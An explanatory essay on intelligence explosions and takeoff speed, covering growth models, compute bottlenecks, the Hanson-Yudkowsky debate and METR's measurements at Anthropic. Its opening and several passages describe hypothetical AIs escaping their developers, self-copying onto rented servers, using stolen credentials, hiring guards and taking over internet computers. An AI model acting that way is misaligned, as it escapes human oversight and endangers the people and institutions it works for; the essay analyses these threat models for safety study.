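# Bounded AI and Runaway AI: How an Intelligence Explosion Changes the Threat

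## The question and the terms it needs

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems design better AI systems, which design better ones still, so that AI ability grows at an accelerating rate until it far exceeds human ability. Much of the writing on the dangers of advanced AI assumes a process like this. But it may never happen, and an AI might do great harm without it. Two invented cases show how the threat differs with and without an intelligence explosion.

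In one scenario, an AI about as good at programming and persuasion as a strong human professional copies itself from the company that built it onto a few rented servers. It pays for the servers by doing freelance work online, but it cannot make itself smarter. In another, an AI inside a laboratory finds a better way to train AIs and uses it to train a successor, which then finds an even better way. Within weeks, the newest version outperforms every human expert in every field anyone tests.

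The people who have to deal with the first AI face an opponent whose abilities don't change. Its developer still has the original, so engineers can test it to learn roughly what the escaped copy can do, and what they learn in the first week still holds in the tenth. Their difficulty is finding the servers the copy runs on before it gets many more. In the second case, the laboratory tests a system on Monday and has a better one by Friday, so the test results are out of date. Governments would have the same problem on a larger scale. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research group Forethought, warns that human institutions would have to make decisions much faster than they normally can, with no time for long deliberation or trial and error.

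### What an AI needs in order to run

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. The software gives the model a goal and tools, such as a web browser, a command line, an email account and perhaps a payment card. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and the model picks the next action. This can go on for hours with nobody watching. Both of the AIs above are agents.

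Training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until it does well on an enormous body of examples. This takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in data centres, which are buildings full of computers and cooling equipment that can draw as much electricity as a town. The largest training runs of 2025 probably took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the law blog Inside Privacy's digest of an international expert report. The finished model is a file, and for many strong models, one server with about eight chips can run a copy.

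If a modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second, an eight-chip server running nonstop would need roughly four hundred years to repeat one of those training runs. An AI on a few rented servers can therefore copy itself easily but can't feasibly train its own replacement from scratch there, although it can still try modifications that need less computing power.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) uses "compute" to mean the hardware and processing capacity needed to develop and run AI. The resources that matter here are compute, money and physical reach (robots, laboratories, vehicles, and people willing to do what the AI asks). The AI doesn't need to own them legally. With a stolen password, it could use a data centre as if it had leased it, until somebody noticed.

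### Self-improvement, explosion and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI builds a better AI, which is then better at building the next one. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) borrows computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between weak and strong forms. In the weak form, a system gets better at its tasks while its method of improvement stays the same, and the returns diminish. In the strong form, the method improves too.

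It is unclear how much human help a loop of AI improvement can include and still count as recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group at an October 2026 event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit. The group set out to list the conditions under which it would make sense to go ahead with recursive self-improvement, but soon found that it had to agree on what the term meant. If AI only has to speed up some of the steps in making the next model, recursive self-improvement seems to be happening already. If people only supply hardware and approve each proposed step, they may keep approving steps they no longer understand because the AI argues that the steps are safe. It seems better to treat the loop as a matter of degree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point beyond which the system's own work drives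 most of its further improvement.

An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement whose gains compound, so that capability rises at an accelerating rate. Many self-improvement loops would not accelerate. Suppose the first new generation is 10 per cent better than its parent, and each later gain is half the one before. The improvements never end, but capability levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. If every generation gained the full 10 per cent, and took no longer to build than the one before, there would be no such ceiling.

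The classic argument for an intelligence explosion comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't specify how long the explosion would last. It is compatible with a weekend or a century, and most of the later dispute is about which to expect.

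That is the dispute about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far above human level. Bostrom sorted takeoffs by calendar time in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 6*, a reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, gives the ranges:

- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days.

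The ranges matter because they affect how much people could do during a takeoff. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports Bostrom's view that a slow takeoff would give governments time to react and developers time to test each more powerful system before building the next, while a fast one would leave hardly any time for either.

"Foom" is an informal name, apparently a sound effect, for an intelligence explosion that takes hours to months, which leaves people little time to react. That covers most of Bostrom's fast range and the short end of his moderate one. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page on the discussion forum LessWrong, gives a slightly different range of "minutes, days, or months" and treats foom as the same thing as a hard takeoff.

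Some researchers use "slow" differently, measuring takeoff by economic growth instead of elapsed time. The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. World output has never doubled in as little as four years, and a takeoff that is slow by this definition could easily be moderate by Bostrom's. Two people can therefore disagree about whether takeoff will be slow while expecting much the same future.

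The AI on the rented servers is a bounded AI, meaning one that does not improve its own intelligence and starts with modest resources. The AI in the laboratory is a runaway AI, meaning one that is undergoing or has undergone a fast intelligence explosion. Neither term implies disobedience, and a runaway AI might do exactly what its developers hoped. An AI is rogue when it acts outside human control and against what its developers and users intend, which even an ordinary AI can do.

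Official documents more often use the term "loss of control". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies it to AI systems that come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". A rogue AI that a technician can still unplug does not meet that description. But the term is broader than "rogue" in one respect, because people could deliberately cause a loss of control by releasing a highly autonomous system.

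Containment means limiting what an AI can reach, and isolating or switching off the machines it runs on, while people still control its surroundings. In the first case, this could be as simple as a cloud company closing an account. Fighting means acting against an AI that holds resources people do not control and that resists removal. Suppose the freelancing AI had spent its earnings on hardware in several countries and hired guards who believed they worked for an ordinary firm. Closing one account would no longer stop it, even if it were no more intelligent than on the day it escaped.

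### Capability, growth and resources

That last example depends on a distinction that discussions of AI risk often blur, between how capable an AI is, how fast its capability is growing, and how many resources it holds. An AI can be high in any one of these and low in the other two.

A chess program on a phone has only capability. It can beat the world champion, but it doesn't improve unless somebody updates it, and it controls nothing beyond the phone. A general model whose weights no longer change also has only capability, though its skills are broader.

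Conitzer ran a small experiment in which a model improved without becoming very capable. As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked a leading AI to train as large a language model as it could from scratch with the computing power available. It did so from a single prompt. When asked to improve the result, it tried and evaluated many kinds of changes, apparently with some success, but the small model was still not very good. A stronger AI made the improvements, so this wasn't recursive self-improvement, but it does illustrate the difference between how fast a system improves and how capable it becomes. A headline about how quickly a system is improving is therefore little guide to the danger unless it also gives the system's level of capability.

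A system can have resources without either. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the main proponents of the foom scenario, gave the example of Cyc. Cyc is a long-running project to write common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand as facts and rules. In *Hard Takeoff*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that he would not fear Cyc even if it ran on a computer the size of the Moon. More hardware would only let the program do the same things faster.

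The three can still reinforce one another, as an example in the essay shows. An AI running on a thousand processors is improving itself so slowly that its planned changes will take another fifty years. It then takes over the poorly defended computers on the internet, which may require little more than patience with machine code. The AI is no smarter at first, but it has far more processing power to use to improve itself, and Yudkowsky thinks that alone could turn its slow progress into a foom. If so, an AI's boundedness depends partly on what it can get access to, and the people guarding the hardware can partly influence whether an explosion starts.

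### How the question arose

For a long time few people asked whether AI could be dangerous without an intelligence explosion, because the explosion seemed to be the whole subject. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century, and that it would be the last invention people need make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted those lines in the 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* but found them too reassuring, and wrote that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length how likely a foom was, and supporters later collected the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

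*What if AI doesn't quite go FOOM?*, a 2010 post on LessWrong, asked a neglected question about what people should do if no intelligence explosion comes. It did not dispute Yudkowsky's case for an explosion, but gave three reasons one might not happen within a century: another catastrophe could strike first, computer hardware could reach physical limits, or there might be no much better software to find. With numbers made up for illustration, the post then described an AI that improves until it runs at 10^25 operations a second, a hundred thousand times its starting speed, and then stops improving. Such an AI might be far below the limits of what a mind could be, but it might still be able to seize every car, satellite and factory that can receive a signal, or to steer political leaders without their noticing. As a stopgap, the post proposed a "shield AI" that would hunt down other AIs growing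 too powerful too quickly, and would itself be forbidden to take more than a set amount of any resource. One reader replied that the lack of an explosion hardly changed the problem, since an AI smart enough to take over the world was smart enough to end human life or vastly improve it.

The AI in the post still has a small intelligence explosion before it hits the ceiling, whereas the AI on the rented servers never improves. Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes on AI risk, took up this harder case in *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* (2022). He argued that AIs of merely human-level ability could overcome civilisation by quickly coming to rival it in population and resources. He compared them to a huge and growing number of highly skilled people on another planet, trying to bring civilisation down over the internet. The argument relies on resources and doesn't require superhuman intelligence.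 Whether such AIs could gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, superiority great enough for complete world domination, depends heavily on how they would get so much computing power.

By 2026 the question had become practical, because AI companies had begun to pursue recursive self-improvement. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) summarises three futures sketched by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models: progress stalls, efficiency gains compound while people continue to set the direction, or AI takes over the whole loop. Only the last is full recursive self-improvement. The older debate largely passed over the possibility that an AI could be able to improve itself but decline to. *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2026) argues that most AIs with the ability would have very good reasons not to use it. The paper adds that people might build dangerous superintelligent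 AIs without any help from AI, so catastrophe would remain possible even if every AI were reluctant to improve itself.

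## How an intelligence explosion would work

AI companies improve their models by using more chips and finding better software. Software here means everything except the hardware, including a model's design, the way it learns, the data it learns from and the tools around it. An AI that could do the research needed to find better software would be working on its own successor.

### The loop, step by step

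Suppose a company has an AI that can do anything its human researchers do at a computer. The AI proposes a change to the training method, writes the code and tests it on a small model. If the small model does better, the AI keeps the change. Once enough changes have built up, the company trains a large new model with all of them, and the new model takes over the research.

Better software speeds up the next round of research by making AI models more efficient and more capable. If a model of the same ability needs half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Each copy of a more capable model can also do research that its predecessor could not. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that efficiency alone was doubling roughly every six months.

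The AI workforce could be very large, because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. By the same estimate, the chips that trained a leading model in 2025 could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies. But the first AI able to do all the research might be inefficient. If it needed thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

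The new model has to be better at research in particular, or the loop is only the weak form of self-improvement. (The loop also assumes an AI that is willing to take part in it.)

Even if each model is a better researcher than the last, the loop may not accelerate. Forethought shows why with a toy model. It starts with one AI that writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two AIs need three months to write them. If the one after that takes 18, four AIs need four and a half months. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so progress slows.

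Now suppose the second doubling takes only three papers and the third takes four and a half. The doublings then take two months, one and a half months and a little over one month, and if the pattern continued forever, infinitely many of them would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but the workforce also doubles each time, so progress speeds up only if the number of papers needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two.

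### Bostrom's formula

Bostrom put the same contest into a formula, which *Superintelligence 6* restates:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort going into making the system smarter. Recalcitrance is how hard it is to make the system smarter. A laboratory raises optimization power by hiring more good researchers, and it faces higher recalcitrance once it has used up its easy ideas.

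Once an AI does much of the work of improving itself, optimization power rises with the AI's intelligence. If optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as the AI gets smarter, growth is faster than exponential. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel out and intelligence increases by the same amount every year.

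Bostrom gave no units for these quantities, so the formula helps organise the argument but can't produce a forecast. Yudkowsky (2013) tried to make the open question more exact in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it the question of "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much better an AI gets at thinking when it uses its thinking to improve itself.

Yudkowsky illustrated an intelligence explosion with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A reactor's chain reaction depends on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Fermi's reactor had a k of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. That was slow enough to control only because a small share of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, output would have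 doubled every tenth of a second at the same k. Yudkowsky did not mean this as evidence about AI, but it does show that the speed of a chain reaction depends on how long each cycle takes as well as on how much growth each cycle produces.

### The economists' version

Economists who study growth have an equation for how research effort turns into better technology, and several recent papers apply it to AI. They replace "intelligence" with a software level A, which usually stands for efficiency, the amount of research work that one chip can support. The equation comes from the economist Charles Jones:

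speed of improvement in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. With a λ of 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. When AIs do all of it, L is the number of chips multiplied by A, because better software lets each chip do more research. Put that into the equation, hold the number of chips fixed and divide by A, and the result is:

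growth rate of A = a constant × A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate and progress accelerates. If the two are equal, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If λ is smaller, growth slows. The usual summary is the ratio r = λ/β, with 1 as the dividing line. (In Bostrom's terms, L^λ is the optimization power and A^(β−1) is the recalcitrance.)

People can estimate r from data on human research, before any AI does research. It equals the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

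Suppose the first doubling of A takes 12 months. The table gives the total months elapsed after a given number of doublings, under four assumptions about how long the later ones take.

| Doublings | Each 20% shorter | All 12 months | Each 10% longer | Each 20% shorter, but never under 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 40 | 60 | 73 | 40 |
| 10 | 54 | 120 | 191 | 54 |
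| 15 | 58 | 180 | 381 | 64 |
| 20 | 59 | 240 | 687 | 74 |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. That takes about 54 months if each doubling is 20 per cent shorter than the last, and about 191 months, or nearly sixteen years, if each is 10 per cent longer. If λ is 1, the first case corresponds to an r of about 1.5 and the second to an r of about 0.9, so a modest difference in r changes the total time by more than eleven years.

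The doubling times shrink fast enough that their total is finite. The first twenty doublings take 59 months, and infinitely many would take 60. On a graph, the curve rises past every finite height before month 60, approaching a vertical line there. Mathematicians call this line a vertical asymptote, which is also the original, technical meaning of "singularity".

The last column adds a floor, so that no doubling takes less than two months. The floor first matters at the tenth doubling, which would otherwise take 1.6 months. From then on, A doubles every two months. This is ordinary exponential growth, so although A grows 64-fold a year, it never becomes infinite. At month 60, when A would reach infinity without the floor, it has doubled 13 times and is about 8,000 times its starting value.

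### Generation time

The floor comes from a simple version of an argument in the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). In the economists' equation, every improvement speeds up research as soon as somebody finds it. In a laboratory, somebody has to test the improvement, build it into a new model and train that model before the improvement can help to find the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

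The howl of a microphone too close to a speaker works the same way. Sound leaves the speaker, crosses the room, enters the microphone and comes out louder. If the microphone were 30 metres away, the volume would rise in steps, each lasting about a tenth of a second. These steps are so short that listeners rarely notice them and a smooth curve describes the sound well enough, but in AI research a step can last months.

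A vertical asymptote is much harder to get when improvement comes in discrete steps. Each trip round the loop adds a finite amount, so reaching an infinite total in a finite time takes infinitely many trips within that time. The trips must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough that their lengths add up to a finite time. Trips of a half, a quarter and an eighth of a year, and so on, add up to one year. Trips of a half, a third and a quarter of a year, and so on, also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The size of each gain hardly matters by comparison, as long as the gains don't add up to a finite total.

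In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that would meet the condition. Suppose computers take two years to double in speed, and AI researchers running on those computers do the work behind the doubling. The researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. In practice, each doubling of computer speed has taken more labour and money than the last, and a factory needs time to make a new kind of chip no matter how fast the chip's designers think.

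Ord finds it highly unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades. Improving pretraining, the first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities, takes months. An AI can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but that software contributes only a small part of the AI's research ability, and the gains from rewriting it would probably soon run out.

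Growth can be faster than exponential without having an asymptote. Suppose every trip round the loop takes exactly two months, but A doubles on the first trip, triples on the second, quadruples on the third and so on. After ten months A has risen 720-fold, and its doubling time keeps falling towards zero. But the loop has run a finite number of times by any given date, so A is finite too. This kind of growth can't happen in the economists' equation, because there anything faster than exponential has an asymptote. A smooth model can produce it only with a carefully chosen equation, such as one in which A grows at a rate of A × log(A). In a model with steps, it happens whenever the proportional gains keep growing and the generation time can't fall to zero.

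If a company's AI improved by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next and 30 per cent the month after, and the pattern continued, its capability would grow faster than exponentially but never reach infinity. The company would therefore be wrong to conclude from those figures that it was heading for a vertical asymptote.

The floor in the table applies to doubling time, which is a stricter limit than a floor on generation time. If the generation time stops falling, growth becomes an ordinary exponential only if each trip around the loop multiplies A by the same factor. Ord finds that plausible and describes an explosion in phases. Progress begins at the exponential rate that human researchers can sustain, accelerates as AIs shorten the loop, settles at a much faster exponential rate once machines run all of it, and then levels off near some limit.

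None of this makes an explosion safe. A foom requires fast progress, and an asymptote is only one idealised way of getting it. If AI made research ten times faster and the pace then stayed constant, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

### Whether ideas get harder to find too quickly

The most general objection to an intelligence explosion is that r is below 1. Yudkowsky laid out the argument for this objection before arguing against it. For many problems in computer science, each equal step of improvement takes several times as much computing as the one before. Suppose an AI's return on its work is only the logarithm of that work. A million units of work would return six, and reinvesting those six would return less than one. In such a world, millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve little more than one copy, and companies might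 not bother to run them.

Yudkowsky's main counterexample was human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, as it might have if each gain in intelligence were much harder to achieve than the last. People have also never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge or speed up their own brains, as an AI could. Yudkowsky admitted that this account of evolution was very simplified. It is also indirect evidence about r, because natural selection produces improvements in a very different way from laboratory research.

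More direct evidence comes from comparing the growth of AI software with the growth of the research behind it. Forethought collected estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, and 3.5 for programs that solve a standard type of logic puzzle. After allowing for gains that these measures miss, Forethought's best guess was between 1 and 4. It then lowered this to between 0.5 and 2, because the supply of chips had always grown in the past but would not grow during a software-only explosion.

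The estimates treat research as a single quantity. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI points out the odd implication that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Efficiency gains supply more AI labour for the first group, while capability gains move tasks from the second group to the first.

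An explosion then needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit progress. If only capability improves, the company has to spread a fixed number of AI workers over more and more tasks. Tadepalli estimated returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must be above 1 for an explosion. These estimates are very uncertain, with the range for efficiency running from 0.45 to 2.52. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and come from the past.

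An efficiency return (r) of 1.07 would count as an explosion, but not as a foom. In the simple model from the table, with λ at 1, each doubling would be about 4 per cent shorter than the last. If the first takes 12 months, the first ten take about 99 months, compared with 120 under exponential growth. Conversely, a fizzle can be quick at first. In an example from Forethought, r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes one month. Each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. The loop's speed when AI takes over the research can therefore matter as much to the people living through it as whether r is above or below 1.

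Diminishing returns must eventually end an intelligence explosion, because there is a limit to what a fixed set of chips can do. People disagree about how far away that limit is. Forethought argues that it is unlikely to lie just above human level, because humans were the first animals on Earth intelligent enough to do science, and there is no reason to think they are near the maximum.

### Computing power and experiments

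In AI research, people mostly find out whether an idea works by running experiments, which require chips. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million brilliant AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run experiments.

Whether limited computing power would prevent an intelligence explosion depends on how far research labour can replace it. Two inputs are substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, and complements if each is of little use without the other, like taxis and drivers. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimated the relationship from data on AI companies and got opposite answers from two models. Computing power and research labour were strong substitutes in the basic model, but strong complements in another that accounted for the growing size of experiments at the scale of the leading AI models. In that case, more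 research labour alone would not be enough.

A standard formula from economics shows how much this matters. With computing power K, research labour L and equal weights on the two, the pace of progress is:

pace = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how easily one input replaces the other. If ρ is negative and K stays at 1 while L grows without limit, the labour term shrinks to zero and the pace cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). With a ρ of −0.4, a figure that Epoch AI took from a study of American manufacturing, even infinitely many perfect researchers would speed up progress only about sixfold. With a ρ of −0.2, the limit is 32-fold.

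In the Forethought note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the economist Tom Davidson gives many reasons to doubt that figures from manufacturing apply. The figures come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by factors of thousands or more. They also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster.

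His strongest reply is that research needs experiments, and chips are only a means of running them. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given kind, so the supply of experiments grows even if the supply of chips doesn't. Software also kept improving during a period of about a decade when the number of experiments close in size to the largest models that anyone could run was falling, because training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips. This is evidence against the objection that only experiments of that size count. Researchers can also learn from small trials, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of the computing power.

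That is good evidence against the strictest form of the objection. It is weaker evidence about a world with no new chips, because total computing power rose enormously over the same decade, and some of the software progress may have been easy gains made possible by each increase in scale. A summary posted under *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much the outcome depends on the role of computing power. If computing power accounts for two-thirds of the contribution to research, then only the remaining third grows as AI takes over, which cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. If efficiency gains multiply experiments as well as researchers, most of that cut disappears. Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments, so its 49 per cent doesn't settle the question either.

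Davidson guessed that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips would barely slow the early part of an explosion but could stop it later. He gave a 10 to 40 per cent chance of a very large explosion, in which software gains alone would be equivalent to a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power in under a year.

### Work that has to happen in order

Some delays don't depend on the number of chips. Pretraining a leading model can take months, so if every model has to be trained from scratch, each generation will take months too. Forethought replies that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training, giving up some capability in exchange. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, the next run can use ten times as much effective compute and still finish in a third of the time, so a two-month run would take about 20 days. Training time would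 then delay an explosion and make it less sudden, but not prevent it.

Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, makes a broader objection in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026). Trammell notes that in the usual growth equation, research can go arbitrarily fast if enough researchers work on it at once. But no number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find a possible improvement, install it and test it before looking for the next one. Similarly, the later steps of a training run have to wait for the earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs side by side but don't shorten any of them.

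A million AI researchers also have to avoid duplicating work and keep up with one another's results. Companies are building tools for this, such as systems that coordinate teams of AI agents. The course of the explosion depends on how fast these tools improve. If they keep pace with the growing workforce, coordination doesn't slow the explosion. If they improve somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, AI speeds up progress once, but progress doesn't keep accelerating.

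AIs have some advantages here, because copies of one model can share code and notes without any training period. But copies tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests that quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Niels Bohr. Almost nobody has measured how well large groups of AIs divide up research, so this limit is even less certain than r.

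### Benthall's objection

In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Sebastian Benthall (2017) criticized Bostrom's argument on the basis of recalcitrance. Part of his case is the straight-line result above, that there is no explosion if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence. In the economists' version, with λ at 1, that assumption amounts to an r of 0.5. This value is possible but pessimistic, since it is at the bottom of the range that Forethought gives for fixed hardware.

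The more original part of the paper looks at one skill, prediction, which any intelligent system needs. Benthall models a predictor that follows Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs in the light of evidence. The predictor can improve in only four respects:

- It can calculate more accurately, but only until its calculations are perfect.
- It can calculate faster, but only up to the limit of its hardware.
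- It can't improve its prior, meaning the beliefs it starts with before seeing any evidence, because it has no basis for choosing better ones.
- It can collect better data, but it has to get them from the outside world.

Benthall concluded that an AI can't make itself explosively more intelligent just by rewriting its own program. It would need better hardware and more data, and those depend on its surroundings.

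Accuracy and speed have real limits, but these prevent an explosion only if AI is already close to them. If today's software could become at most a million times more efficient, its efficiency could still double about twenty times. The argument about the prior applies only to a single predictor in isolation. A language model's prior, the assumptions it starts with before it sees any data, depends on its design and training method. Developers improve these by building several versions, testing them and keeping the best, and an AI could do the same for its successor. In Benthall's terms this counts as learning from data, so the objection depends on whether the AI can get the data it needs.

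Forethought replies that software progress partly consists of getting the same ability from less data. An AI could develop better learning methods inside a data centre, where it can generate tests and check the results itself, and then apply them to whatever outside data it has. This weakens the objection considerably for programming and mathematics, but less for subjects in which nobody has recorded the relevant facts. For example, no learning method can extract an untested drug's side effects from data that don't contain them. An explosion might therefore produce an AI that is far ahead of people in some fields and held back in others. Benthall himself described the objection as "not a decisive argument", and left open how hard it would be to acquire data and hardware.

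### Loops that include chips and factories

Everything so far assumes a fixed number of chips, which is the hardest case for an explosion. In reality the supply would keep growing, and AI could help increase it. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, distinguish three feedback loops: AI can write better AI software, design better chips, and, with robots, build and run more chip factories. An explosion might run on the software loop alone, on software and chip design together, or on all three.

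More chips help even without closing these extra loops. Suppose r is 0.5, so that software progress would fizzle on fixed hardware. If the number of chips doubles every year, software in the model eventually doubles every year too. Steady growth in chips can prevent a fizzle, but it can't by itself make progress accelerate indefinitely. That would require chip growth to speed up too, which the chip-design and factory loops could cause.

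Returns in chip design look strong. Forethought cites an estimate that the cost of computing on AI chips halved about five times for every doubling of cumulative research spending between 2006 and 2022, though the estimate may be somewhat too high. These returns are less impressive because each cycle of the loop takes years. A new design has to be manufactured before anyone can run an AI on it, and new factories need construction sites, machines and electricity.

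The loops can also reinforce one another. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which progress in one field helps research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simple simulation with software research fully automated and just 5 per cent of other research automated, the model reached a singularity, where growth becomes infinite, within six years. Given Ord's argument about generation time, this result is best read as a sign that growth becomes very fast before something outside the model slows it down.

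The type of loop affects how much warning people would get. Better software can spread through existing data centres in the time it takes to train and copy a model. Hardly anyone outside the company might notice. An explosion that relied on new chips would have to wait for new factories, which take years to build and are hard to hide.

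## Whether an intelligence explosion is under way, and how fast it could go

Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about foom, a very fast intelligence explosion, for several weeks in late 2008 on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. Neither had any data on AI doing AI research, because no AI could do it yet. Some data now exist, mostly from 2026, and are easier to interpret with the two men's predictions in mind.

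### The 2008 debate

Yudkowsky expected one AI project, possibly a small team with a few good ideas, to pull far ahead of everyone else. He thought this would take "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and that the AI would then be able to produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He argued partly from biology that a modest change in design can have enormous effects, since a human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same layout, but only humans have been to the Moon. He also thought that rival AIs would be too different internally to exchange improvements, so the leader's gains would not spread to the others.

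Hanson expected fast growth too, but thought the whole economy would share in it. By his estimates, the world economy took roughly a thousand years to double in the farming era and about fifteen in the industrial era. Another jump of that size would make the economy double every few weeks or months. He doubted that a single project could make the jump. No single farm or factory outgrew the rest of the world in the earlier transitions, because people copied, bought and stole new methods. He thought AI would also improve through many small advances by many teams, and that a capable AI would need a huge store of knowledge as well as a clever design. He also expected the jump to come from emulations, which are copies of particular human brains running on computers.

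The history of language models supports parts of both accounts. Hanson was right that AI would need a lot of knowledge, since developers train these models on an enormous amount of human writing. He was also right that several firms would compete closely, and no small team has overtaken them. But Yudkowsky was closer on how AI would be built. Brain emulation is still far off, and a single general method, training a large network to predict text, has produced programs that translate, write software and prove theorems.

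Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about how to read new evidence. In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After three days of training, it won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view, because a simple design had surpassed human ability without any store of human knowledge. Hanson replied that simple tools have long beaten people at single tasks, such as sorting lists, and that such success is weak evidence about a machine that could do most jobs.

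Their main disagreement is unresolved because both predicted what would happen once AI did most of the work of improving AI, and no company has publicly reached that point.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The most detailed public evidence on how close a company is to that point comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do and what risks they pose. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

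METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is very uncertain, and METR would not be surprised if the pace were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times the earlier one.

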